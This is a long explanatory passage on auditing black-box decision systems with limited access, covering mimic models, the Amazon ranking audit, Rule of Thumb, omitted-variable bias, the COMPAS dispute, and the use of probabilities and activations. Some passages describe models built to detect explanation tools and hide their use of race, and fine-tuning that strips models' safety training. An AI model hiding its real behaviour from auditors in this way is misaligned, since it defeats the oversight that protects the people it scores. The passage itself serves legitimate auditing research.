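Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They first measured how close its words were in meaning to the class name. Random words scored 0.03. On ResNet50, an older type of network, UNBOX scored 0.64, compared with 0.77 for CLIPDissect, which uses the classifier's parameters and a set of images. On a vision transformer, a more recent type, UNBOX scored 0.49 and beat all three rivals with more access. This measure doesn't quite test faithfulness because, as the team acknowledges, if a classifier really recognises snorkels by the water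 around them, "water" is the right description but gets a low score. When they measured how well the words matched real photographs of each class, the best rival was clearly ahead on both networks, by 0.85 to 0.56 and 0.63 to 0.43.

Two further tests used datasets with known shortcuts. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. A classifier can use the shortcut to do well on average and still fail on the birds or people that don't fit it, so the team reported worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

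| How the team or earlier researchers found the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| UNBOX, from output probabilities | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| DEXTER, from the classifier's parameters | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| B2T, from the data | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| LADDER, from the data | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Correct group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

UNBOX came within 4 percentage points of the best method on Waterbirds and within about 1 point on CelebA, but these scores measure new classifiers rather than the explanations. UNBOX produced words such as "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds. The team then used the words to sort the training images into groups and trained a classifier to do well on every group. An outsider who could only query the model could have found the words, but couldn't have sorted the images or trained the new classifier without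 access to the training images. Starting from "a picture of a bird" instead of a random object also helped the search.

UNBOX does worst when a classifier relies on something that is hard to put into words. It failed on howler monkeys, which often appear among dense leaves in ImageNet photos. The classifier seems to respond to fine textures and shapes in the foliage, so rewriting the prompt hardly changed the probability. The search went back and forth without settling on a description.

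## Explaining a system from its past decisions alone

Anyone can search Amazon's website and see which products come first, but a shopper can't give a product another 500 reviews, or turn it into one of Amazon's own brands, and see whether it moves up the page. To learn how Amazon ranks products, an investigator has to collect real search results and look for patterns in them. A journalist with a leaked file of loan decisions is also limited to past results. Neither can apply LIME, SHAP or counterfactual search to the system itself, because these methods require the system's outputs for made-up inputs.

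### Training a mimic model

The usual workaround has two steps:

1. Train a mimic model to predict the system's recorded outputs from the recorded features.
2. Query the mimic as often as necessary, and explain it with a method such as SHAP or LIME.

Rawal and colleagues point out that each step adds its own error. The mimic may work differently from the system, and the explanation may misdescribe the mimic.

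An investigator can test a mimic on records kept out of its training, but a mimic can match the system on all of them and still misrepresent the system's reasons. If the existing customers in the invented lender's file are exactly the people with stable incomes, a mimic that ignores income can reproduce every score. The test records follow the same pattern, so neither they nor more records like them can expose the mistake. The investigator would need an applicant who is an existing customer or has a stable income, but not both.

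The second error can occur even if the mimic is a perfect copy, because LIME's coefficients, for example, depend on a setting the investigator chooses.

An investigator can avoid the second error by choosing a mimic that people can read directly. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) warns that rule-based models trained on decision records are often inaccurate or too complex to read. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used additive models instead. They tested the approach on a score that the Chicago police used to predict who would be involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and stated that the score used only eight. The team trained the mimic on all 16, and the eight unused features, which included race and sex, had no importance in it. The test was demanding because those eight features were informative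 in a second additive model, trained on what actually happened to people.

The approach worked much less well on COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10. Every mimic that Tan and colleagues trained was typically off by about 2 points. A random forest did only slightly better than a linear model, with an error of 2.02 compared with 2.11. Cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1, so a shortage of records was probably not the main problem. An explanation of any of these mimics would describe COMPAS only loosely.

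### The Amazon audit

The best-known use of a mimic on a shop's rankings is a journalistic investigation, The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021). The American news organisation ran 11,342 popular searches on Amazon in January 2021 and analysed the 3,492 whose first page included Amazon's own brands or products available only on Amazon. These "Amazon brands" made up 5.8% of the products but took the top spot in 19.5% of the searches.

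That could happen without favouritism if Amazon's products were better. The Markup therefore compared the first and second unsponsored products on the same page, which gave 1,415 pairs. It trained a random forest to pick the product that Amazon had put first, using seven features:

- the difference in star ratings
- the difference in the number of reviews
- whether the product was an Amazon brand
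- whether Amazon sold it
- whether Amazon shipped it
- whether it was among the most clicked products
- a random number, as a control.

The forest predicted correctly 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Markup then measured each feature's importance by training one forest on that feature alone and another on all the other features.

| Feature | Accuracy using only this feature | Points of accuracy lost without it |
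|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand | 70.7% | 9.7 |
| Sold by Amazon | 61.5% | 0.8 |
| Random number | 49.3% | 0.9 |

Being an Amazon brand ranks first on both measures. "Sold by Amazon" is the second-best feature by itself, yet removing it hurts performance no more than removing the random number does. This is probably because Amazon sells nearly all of its own brands itself, so a forest that uses the Amazon-brand feature already has much of the same information.

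Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with five mimics: a random forest with The Markup's settings, another with the software's default settings, and three versions of logistic regression. The table gives the share of importance that each mimic assigned to four of the seven features.

| Mimic model | Test accuracy | Amazon brand | Number of reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
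| Forest, The Markup's settings | 0.69 | 0.853 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Forest, default settings | 0.69 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.082 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression, default settings | 0.71 | 0.650 | 0.042 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression, penalty that removes features | 0.72 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, penalty that shrinks weights | 0.69 | 0.587 | 0.032 | 0.245 | 0.018 |

All five mimics rank "Amazon brand" first, but their other rankings differ. Reviews come second in both forests, "sold by Amazon" comes second in two of the three logistic regressions, and the third uses only the brand. SHAP and LIME explanations of the mimics also differ. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on Rashomon sets, finds that such conflicts are common among models in a set. Rawal and colleagues conclude that a company could contest this kind of audit by choosing another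 mimic that predicts equally well.

Test accuracy is little help in choosing between the mimics. If the team tested them on the 283 pairs it explained, a fifth of the data, chance alone would typically shift each accuracy by nearly 3 points, which is the full gap between the highest and lowest accuracies in the table.

Still, the disagreement is less damaging than it looks. The default forest gives the random number almost as much importance as the brand, although that number can't have affected Amazon's rankings. This suggests that the forest memorised its training data, which The Markup had tried to prevent by limiting each tree to three questions. An auditor could reasonably reject that mimic. Importance is also calculated differently for forests and logistic regressions, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that differing explanations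 don't prove that two models work differently. The claim that reviews came second depended on the choice of mimic, but the finding about Amazon's own brands held in all of them.

More seriously, every mimic was wrong about roughly three pairs in ten, so explaining any of them leaves much of Amazon's behaviour unexplained. It's also unclear whether the records come from a single system. Amazon didn't dispute the data or the analysis, but it denied favouring its brands in search. It said listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements" rather than search results. About 84% of the Amazon brands in the top spot had that label. If Amazon's description is right, a mimic trained on these pages imitates a ranking system and a promotional scheme combined.

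### Rule of Thumb

Rawal and colleagues propose a method called Rule of Thumb, which works directly from the records. It estimates the output as

output ≈ F(G + the sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the features that are known).

G is a constant that gives the best estimate when nothing is known about the case. Each fⱼ is a function of one feature, and its value is the amount by which learning that feature should raise or lower the estimate. For a numerical score, F leaves the sum unchanged. For a yes-or-no decision, it turns the sum into a probability. So far this is an ordinary additive model, but the estimate has to be as good as possible for every subset of the features, not just for the full set. The fitting procedure achieves this by hiding features at random:

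1. Take a recorded case and keep each feature with probability p, dropping the others.
2. Add up G and the contributions of the features that remain, and compare the estimate with the recorded output.
3. Adjust G and the functions to reduce the error, and repeat with other cases and other random selections.

Random dropping avoids going through every subset, and the procedure uses only the outputs already in the file. To explain a decision, the investigator looks up the contribution of each of its feature values and treats the largest, positive or negative, as the most important. The fitting is done only once and took about 19 minutes in the team's largest experiment, where each further explanation took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

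On the Amazon data, Rule of Thumb usually ranked "Amazon brand" first and often ranked "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues take the second ranking as a sign that Amazon may also favour other companies' products when it sells them, and say the mimics had hidden this. But two of their own logistic regressions also ranked "sold by Amazon" second, and The Markup had already found it to be the second-best single feature.

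Rule of Thumb fits a formula to a system's recorded outputs. That formula is itself a model of the system, although the team presents the method as needing no mimic. For yes-or-no decisions, it closely resembles logistic regression. People can read the formula directly, as they can the additive mimics of Tan and colleagues, so this avoids the error of explaining a mimic. The error of fitting the formula remains, because the system may work in another way.

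### Agreement with human annotators

Rawal and colleagues also tested Rule of Thumb on a language model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals. Law students had marked the passages in each case that they considered responsible for the judgment. The team measured how well the explanations separated marked passages from unmarked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. Over 101 cases, Rule of Thumb averaged 0.77, SHAP 0.74, a gradient-based method 0.65 and LIME 0.62. Random explanations scored 0.47.

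These figures measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The students marked what mattered to the judgment without knowing how the model worked. If the model had reached the right result through a shortcut, such as a phrase that often appears in rejected appeals, an explanation that revealed the shortcut would have scored badly. The team dropped every case the model got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't rule out shortcuts. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The lead over SHAP is also small for a sample of 101 cases.

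The test on court cases also relied on more than records. Rule of Thumb needs text in numerical form, and the team took the numbers from inside the model it was explaining, which an outsider couldn't do. In a second test, closer to an outsider's position, the team used numbers from an unrelated model to explain how OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano classified film reviews. Rule of Thumb scored 0.72 for agreement with human annotations, compared with 0.50 for random explanations.

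An experiment with deceptive models is better evidence of faithfulness, because the team knew which features the models used. Each model decided by race or gender when it received data about real people, but switched to an irrelevant feature when it detected the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP submit. In each of ten tests, Rule of Thumb ranked the true feature first for at least 89% of people. The method that the model was built to fool did so for no more than 5% of people in nine tests and for 35% in the other. Rule of Thumb never used artificial inputs, so the trick couldn't affect it. But each model based its real decisions on a single feature, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for good predictors.

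### Features that predict the output and features that change it

Because it uses only past decisions, Rule of Thumb identifies features that help predict the output, but changing those features might not change the output. For example, suppose the invented lender has a file on 100 existing customers with stable incomes, half of them in high-risk areas. Customers in those areas score 70 and the others score 100. The file also records who rents their home, which the lender's formula doesn't use. Of the 50 customers in high-risk areas, 40 rent, compared with 10 of the 50 elsewhere.

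Renters therefore score 76 on average and everyone else averages 94, although renting does not affect anyone's score. When Rule of Thumb drops the area during fitting, renting is the best remaining predictor of the score, so the fit gives it a negative contribution. The results below assume that the fit minimises squared error.

| | High-risk area | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score of changing only this feature | −30 | 0 |
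| Rule of Thumb, keeping each feature 90% of the time | −28.6 | −2.5 |
| Rule of Thumb, keeping each feature 50% of the time | −27.0 | −9.9 |
| Rule of Thumb, keeping each feature 10% of the time | −29.0 | −16.3 |

A renter in a high-risk area who read the third row as advice and bought a home nearby would still score 70. But renting is a useful clue for someone trying to guess the lender's scores without knowing the addresses. Its importance in the explanation depends on p, which the investigator chooses. Rawal and colleagues argue that their fitting problem has a single best solution under suitable conditions, but that solution holds only for a given p and a given type of function.

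An ordinary additive mimic, fitted without dropping any features, would give exactly −30 and 0 in this file. It can separate the two features because the file includes people with every combination of them. A mimic may therefore be better for finding out which features a system uses. If everyone in high-risk areas rented and nobody else did, no method could separate the two features from the records alone.

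"Sold by Amazon" may be like renting. If Amazon's system responded only to the brand, being sold by Amazon would still predict a high position, because Amazon sells nearly all of its own brands. The Markup's finding that removing the feature lowered accuracy by less than a point fits this explanation. The weight that the feature received in two of the logistic regressions is evidence against it, because those regressions also took the brand into account. The result from Rule of Thumb is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that Amazon moves a product up the page because Amazon is the seller.

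Rawal and colleagues don't claim that their method shows causation. They argue that a predictive link can still be useful to regulators, because the EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't strictly require proof of causation to establish that a platform favours its own products. The method also suits the AI Act's rules on access, which give authorities a system's data more readily than the ability to query it.

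Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish three things people mean when they call a feature important: changing it might change the real outcome, such as whether a borrower repays; leaving it out might make predictions less accurate; or changing it might change the model's output. Their method, Cohort Shapley, introduced in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), also needs only recorded outputs. It starts with the average score of everyone in the data, narrows the group to people who share the applicant's features, one feature at a time, and records how the average changes.

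For a renter in a high-risk area, the average falls from 85 to 70. Taking the area first attributes all 15 points to the area, while taking renting first attributes 9 points to renting and 6 to the area. Averaged over the two orders, the area accounts for 10.5 points and renting for 4.5. This method avoids the choice of p, but the investigator has to decide which people count as similar, and with many features there may be few people left to average.

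Cohort Shapley thus also credits a feature that the lender never uses. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial but consider it an advantage, because it lets them measure how race is associated with COMPAS scores even though, by their account, COMPAS was trained without race. Similarly, if the law protected renters from discrimination, a regulator would want to know about the 18-point gap in average scores, whatever its cause. An investigator could confidently report that gap from the records, but not that the lender deducts points for renting.

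## When the system uses features nobody outside can see

In the renting example, the file contained a feature that the lender never used. A system may also use a feature that the file leaves out, which is harder to notice.

Some systems add information that the user didn't provide. A lender can use an applicant's name to fetch a report from a credit bureau, and a company's chatbot can add a system prompt and passages from internal documents to whatever the customer types. In other systems the input is on record but its meaning is secret, such as a column headed "Z7" in a leaked file. A neural network can also form features during training that even its owner may have no name for.

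### How a hidden input distorts the visible ones

Suppose the invented lender checks each applicant's area against its unpublished list of high-risk areas. An investigator has a file of past scores with each person's income and customer status, but no addresses. Among applicants without a stable income, 10% of existing customers and 60% of non-customers live in a high-risk area.

| | Score outside the high-risk areas | Score inside them | Share living inside them | Average score |
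|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 60 | 30 | 10% | 57 |
| New customers | 50 | 20 | 60% | 32 |

The investigator sees averages of 57 and 32, and concludes that being a customer adds 25 points. The lender's formula adds only 10. The other 15 come from a 30-point penalty that existing customers are 50 percentage points less likely to get.

The same thing happens with any score of the form a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, where X₁ is a visible yes-or-no feature and X₂ is hidden. The average score is a + b₁ + b₂ × (average X₂) among people with the visible feature, and a + b₂ × (average X₂) among people without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

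apparent effect = b₁ + b₂ × (difference between the two groups' averages of X₂).

For the lender, that is 10 + (−30) × (0.1 − 0.6) = 25. If X₁ is a quantity such as income, the investigator fits a line instead of comparing two groups, and the slope comes out as

b₁ + b₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two features rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, measures how much X₁ varies. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that accurate predictions don't justify reading the slope as the feature's own effect.

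The extra term disappears only if the hidden feature has no effect on the score or is unrelated to the visible one. Collecting more records doesn't shrink the term, which can even reverse the sign of the visible feature's apparent effect. If 60% of existing customers and 10% of new ones lived in high-risk areas, being an existing customer would appear to lower the score by 5 points.

An investigator who suspects a hidden feature can still work out how strong its effect would have to be. If the feature is 50 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, it would have to change the score by 50 points to explain the whole 25-point gap. If the investigator knows that no single feature changes the score that much, they can conclude that customer status, or something else besides the suspected feature, also matters.

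Newer tools for people without access to the system face the same limit. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a pretrained model that estimates Shapley-style importance from only a table of features and predictions. According to the paper, such estimates can only be true to the data, since checking them against the system would require queries. For the lender's file, they would attribute points to customer status that are actually due to the area.

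As with renting, the gap in average scores can be useful evidence whatever its cause. *Access Denied* (2025) describes an audit that compared an algorithm's past decisions across gender groups using only tables of right and wrong predictions. The results served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against a government.

### Resubmitting the same applicant

An investigator who can send queries can recover the 10 points without knowing that the areas exist. Someone outside the high-risk areas scores 50 as a new customer and 60 as an existing one, while someone inside them scores 20 as a new customer and 30 as an existing one. The difference is 10 for each person because their area stays the same between submissions.

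The 30-point penalty never shows up in these differences. The only sign of it is that two applicants the investigator can't tell apart score 50 and 20. If each gets the same score every time they are resubmitted, the gap isn't due to chance, and the system must be using something the investigator can't see. An investigator who gives every invented applicant the same address won't see this gap.

The method works only if the hidden feature stays fixed. Suppose the lender takes a new customer's address from the application form but an existing customer's address from its files. Changing customer status then also changes which address the lender looks up. If someone's old address on file is in a high-risk area, their score would fall from 50 to 30, and the drop would appear to come from being a customer.

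This is hard to avoid with a chatbot that retrieves documents. If a customer asks about a loan for a van instead of a car, the search may return a different policy document, and the answer may change because of the document rather than the word. A fixed system prompt causes less trouble, since it is the same in every query. But the explanation holds only under that prompt, which the owner can change at any time.

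Resubmission can also show that the system itself lacks a feature. Suppose the lender's model had never received the area, and had learned from repayment records to give existing customers 25 extra points. Resubmitting an applicant with only their customer status changed would then change the score by 25 points, which correctly describes the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of a university that predicts performance from test scores. If good schooling raises both test scores and later performance, a model that omits schooling gives test scores more weight. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that features correlated with gender can also stand in for a missing feature, so changing an applicant's apparent gender can change the score even if the model learned from unbiased outcomes.

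### Inputs with a secret meaning

If the lender's file did include the area, as a column of zeros and ones headed "Z7", the investigator could compare people with the same value of Z7 and recover both the 10 points and the 30. They still couldn't say what the 30 points were for. If most applicants with a 1 came from a few postcodes, that would suggest a list of areas, but Z7 could also record which branch handled the application, and a regulator might object to only one of these.

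### The COMPAS dispute

The long argument over COMPAS involves both missing inputs and inputs that outsiders misunderstood. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the 2016 investigation that started it. ProPublica filed a public records request with the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, received the scores of 18,610 people and matched them to criminal records. The company that sells COMPAS, then called Northpointe and now equivant, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

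Part of ProPublica's case was about mistakes. The first two rows below are its main evidence, and the last two come from the same data.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |
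| Share who reoffended, among everyone | 51% | 39% |

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the charge of racial bias outright. It argued that ProPublica had ignored the difference in reoffending rates, and that a score is fair if a high rating means about the same risk in each group. The third row roughly meets that standard. The company also objected to counting medium scores as high risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the gap was even wider when only high scores counted, with black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to be rated high risk as white defendants who did not. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also criticised ProPublica's methods.

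Both sides described the data correctly. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't equalise the first two rows and the third at once. This part of the dispute was therefore about what fairness means, and people could argue about that without knowing how COMPAS worked.

ProPublica's other claim did depend on how COMPAS worked. ProPublica used logistic regression to predict who would get a medium or high score from race, sex, age band, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get such a score. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend, the coefficients imply an 18% probability of a medium or high score if he was white and 26% if he was black. On a separate score for violent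 crime, black defendants were 77% more likely to be rated medium or high.

"Everything else" included only the data ProPublica had. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) compared that data with the company's documentation, which groups the questionnaire answers into subscales. Much of the information was still missing, even after county probation records were added.

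| Subscale | Score it affects | Answers available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| Vocation and education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

Even the number of inputs is in dispute. The full questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk assessment uses only six inputs and that most of the rest assess people's needs. The two counts may be partly compatible, since the company could be counting a whole subscale as one input.

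#### What the lowest scores reveal about age

Rudin and colleagues estimated the effect of age without the missing answers by using the direction in which each input moves the score. In the company's published formula, being older, or being older at first arrest, lowers the score, and everything else can only raise it. The lowest scores at each age should therefore belong to people who were first arrested at that age and have nothing else counting against them. A curve through these lowest scores then traces the effect of age, whatever everyone else's hidden answers were.

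The same method works on the invented lender. A high-risk area can only lower a score, so the investigator should compare the highest scores instead of the averages. Among applicants without a stable income, the highest score is 60 for existing customers and 50 for new ones. The difference is 10, which is correct, and it comes from the same records that gave the misleading figure of 25. This method works only if each group includes at least one person who lives outside the high-risk areas and no other hidden feature adds points. Rudin and colleagues had to make similar assumptions, and could check them only for the subscales they had.

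The published formula implied a straight line for age, but the estimated curve bends sharply. Each extra year lowers the violent score by about 0.2 points up to age 22, by 0.07 from 22 to 35, and by less after that. These are raw points, which the company converts to the 1-to-10 score. By this estimate, the score falls almost as much between 18 and 24 as between 24 and 40.

ProPublica had put everyone under 25 into a single age band. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so race could reflect differences in age within the bands. Exact age is therefore the hidden feature in the omitted-variable formula, and the regression's coefficient on race can include part of the effect of age.

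Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. With their most accurate method, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 on the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 on the violent one. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

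That shows that ProPublica's regression couldn't establish that COMPAS relies on race, but it is weaker evidence that COMPAS doesn't rely on it. Race slightly improved the predictions in all eight comparisons that Rudin and colleagues ran, and a model without race may do nearly as well because other features act as proxies for it. They also had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drugs, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

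#### The company's reply

Rudin and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that criminal history explained little of what remained after accounting for age. Two representatives of the company replied, and *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers them. The company described the formula in its guide as "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they were right about the bend in the age curve.

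The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the team had counted charges. When the team switched to arrests, it found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history. The surprising result may therefore have come partly from outsiders misunderstanding a recorded input.

If the hidden answers can only add points, they can explain why someone's score looks too high, but not why it looks too low. Rudin and colleagues listed defendants with long criminal records and very low scores for violence, including one with 22 arrests, 40 charges and a score of 1. They suspect that someone entered data wrongly or left it out, but they can't check.

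The company answered complaints about secrecy by saying that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not have that access. They also report that the company was by then trying to make the model public under a patent.

### Testing whether a file lacks important features

With COMPAS, documentation showed which features were missing from investigators' data. Distill-and-Compare, the method of Tan and colleagues, includes a test for missing features that investigators can use without such documentation. The test requires both people's scores and records of what happened to them.

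1. Train an additive mimic model to predict the system's scores from the features in the file.
2. Train a second additive model on the same features to predict the actual outcomes, such as who reoffended.
3. Compare the two models' curves for each feature. A difference suggests that the system gives the feature more or less weight than the outcomes justify.
4. Check whether the two models' errors are correlated.

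The last step is to test for missing features. In the lender's file without addresses, the mimic gives every new customer without a stable income a score of 32, which is 12 points too high for people in the high-risk areas and 18 too low for everyone else. If people in those areas also default more often, a repayment model that doesn't include the area will overestimate repayment for them and underestimate it for the others, so its errors will tend to go in the same direction as the mimic's.

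Tan and colleagues first checked their mimic on a rule for police stops they already knew. The rule gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for a bulge in clothing and for the sight or sound of criminal activity. The mimic recovered those weights exactly and gave the other features no weight.

On COMPAS, the curves for prior offences were very similar, but the mimic assigned more risk to black defendants, and less to white ones, than the outcomes indicated. The test cast doubt on that comparison, because the correlation between the errors (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.13) suggests that ProPublica's data lacks important features. For the three other systems the team audited, the intervals included zero or came within about 0.01 of it.

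A correlation of about 0.1 is small and can have causes other than missing features. For example, two additive models make similar mistakes when the scores and the outcomes both depend on a combination of features that neither model can represent. For COMPAS, missing features are the more likely explanation, because random forests can represent combinations but mimicked the scores no better than additive models did.

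Rudin and colleagues consider the COMPAS curves invalid because of the unmeasured features. The age curve may be an example. It gives 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, whereas the lowest score at each age is highest for the youngest defendants. Very young defendants may have had less time to collect points on hidden items such as substance abuse, and the mimic would then attribute their lower scores to age. But only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so the dip may also result from the small sample.

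The test detects a missing feature only if the feature also helps to predict outcomes, so it can miss the cases a regulator would most want to find. If people in the lender's high-risk areas repaid just as reliably as everyone else, the 30-point penalty would be entirely unjustified. But leaving area out of the repayment model wouldn't make its predictions worse, so its errors wouldn't be correlated with the mimic's, and the test wouldn't detect the missing feature.

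### Features that a network has formed for itself

Even someone who knows every input to a network may not know which features it computes from them. Suppose a network reads two forms, each of which asks whether the applicant rents (1) or owns (0), and has learned to add 20 points when the answers agree. No input is called "consistency", and nobody programmed the network to check for it.

A list of important inputs can miss this feature. If an applicant rents and says so on both forms, and the baseline is 0 for both answers, switching the first answer to 1 loses 20 points and switching the second regains them. Switching them in the other order reverses the signs, so both Shapley values, which average over the two orders, are zero. Changing one answer at a time shows that both matter, because either change lowers the score by 20 points. But the investigator still has to work out how the answers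 are connected, which is easy with two answers and much harder with thousands of pixels.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that this gap can't be closed from outside, because post-hoc methods have access to inputs and outputs but not the structure between them. This is generally true, but the gap can be small if the hidden feature is built from a single visible input. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia patients after sorting measurements such as breathing rate into ranges. They then fitted an additive surrogate to the network's outputs, using only the original measurements. The surrogate's curves still had steps at the edges of the ranges. Rudin and colleagues similarly found bends in COMPAS's treatment of age. Features that combine many inputs don't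 show up as clearly in any single curve.

An investigator can also describe a network using concepts from outside it. People might tag photographs for water, or loan applicants' letters for carelessness, and the investigator would then see how the network's outputs vary with the tags. Rule of Thumb can use such tags too, because its features don't have to be inputs to the system. The resulting description uses words people understand and suggests experiments, such as removing the water from a photograph to see whether the label changes.

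But the tags can't show that the network has a matching feature inside it. Suppose a network scores applicants using their letters and bank statements, and subtracts 30 points for a spending pattern that nobody has named. If that pattern occurs in 60% of applications with careless letters and 10% of the rest, careless writers will score 15 points lower on average, even if carelessness itself has no effect on the score. Rewriting a careless letter and resubmitting it with the same bank statements would leave the score unchanged, which would show that carelessness wasn't the cause but wouldn't reveal the spending pattern.

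A longer list of concepts leaves less unexplained, but we can't know in advance that any list is complete. Even Steerling-8B needs its unnamed remainder. Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily show which concepts it uses either. Researchers with access to activations often train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from them. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, point out that a successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

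## What partial access adds

A probe needs activations, and the owner of a closed model can supply those without letting anyone copy the model. The owner can also show the probabilities behind an answer, the reasoning that a language model writes out first, or the logs of a system in use. Someone who gets one of these still can't read the model, but they can answer some questions that queries don't answer, and others that would take thousands of queries.

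### Output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and, in normal use, picks one at random according to those probabilities. A user who sees only the reply sees the chosen tokens but not their probabilities.

Suppose a bank has a language model read applicants' letters and reply "approve" or "refuse", and an investigator wants to know whether a sentence about a recent divorce counts against the applicant. The model approves the letter with a probability of 0.50 if the sentence is there and 0.55 if it isn't. An investigator who sees only replies has to send both versions over and over and compare the shares of approvals. The standard formula for the number of replies needed per version is

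n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Here n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 replies per version. If the system shows the probability of "approve", one query per version is enough.

The saving grows quickly as effects get smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a shift from 0.50 to 0.51 would take about 39,000 replies per version. The saving also grows with the number of versions. To test each sentence of a 20-sentence letter at the original precision, the investigator needs 21 versions, which means about 33,000 replies, or 21 queries if the system returns probabilities.

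Probabilities also reveal effects that are too small to change a decision. If the model refuses a weak applicant 999 times in 1,000, a few hundred replies may all be refusals whatever the letter contains. Removing one sentence from the letter could still move the displayed probability of refusal from 0.999 to 0.990. LIME and SHAP work badly on systems that return only decisions, and probabilities help because they can vary while the decision stays the same.

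This advantage shrinks for models that write out reasoning before they answer. The displayed probability depends on that reasoning, and once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the probability will often be close to 0 or 1. Investigators then learn little more from the probability in a single query than from a single reply, so they have to repeat the query and average the probabilities.

Owners have a reason to hide these numbers. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with enough log-probabilities can work out details of a model's design, such as the size of its hidden state.

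### Activations and fine-tuning

Probabilities are still outputs, whereas activations show some of the computation that comes before the output. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a language model panders to its users by answering conservatives and liberals differently. Querying the model can turn up examples of pandering but can't show that it never happens. An auditor with access to activations can also try to train a probe to identify a user's political side from the model's internal state. Casper and colleagues argue that if no probe can do this, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

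A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a model can't use information it doesn't have. But a probe may also fail because it is too simple or is applied to the wrong part of the network.

It also matters whether the investigator can change the activations or only look at them. Charnock and colleagues count looking as gray-box access and changing as white-box. An investigator who can only look is in much the same position as a journalist with a file of past decisions, who can find patterns but not causes. If a lender's network turned out to carry a signal for renting, the investigator would have to remove the signal and see whether the score changed to learn whether the signal affected it. Changing activations also lets testers bring out dangerous behaviour that they would miss if they could change only the inputs.

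Fine-tuning helps explain why a model doesn't do something. A model that doesn't explain how to make a poison may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. A few examples can't teach a model much chemistry, so if it answers correctly after such training, it probably already had the knowledge. With many thousands of examples, this conclusion would be much weaker.

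Developers often add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, so a refusal sometimes comes from a filter rather than the model. An investigator limited to queries can't tell which one produced the refusal, but an investigator who can see the filters' responses can. Charnock and colleagues include those responses in gray-box access.

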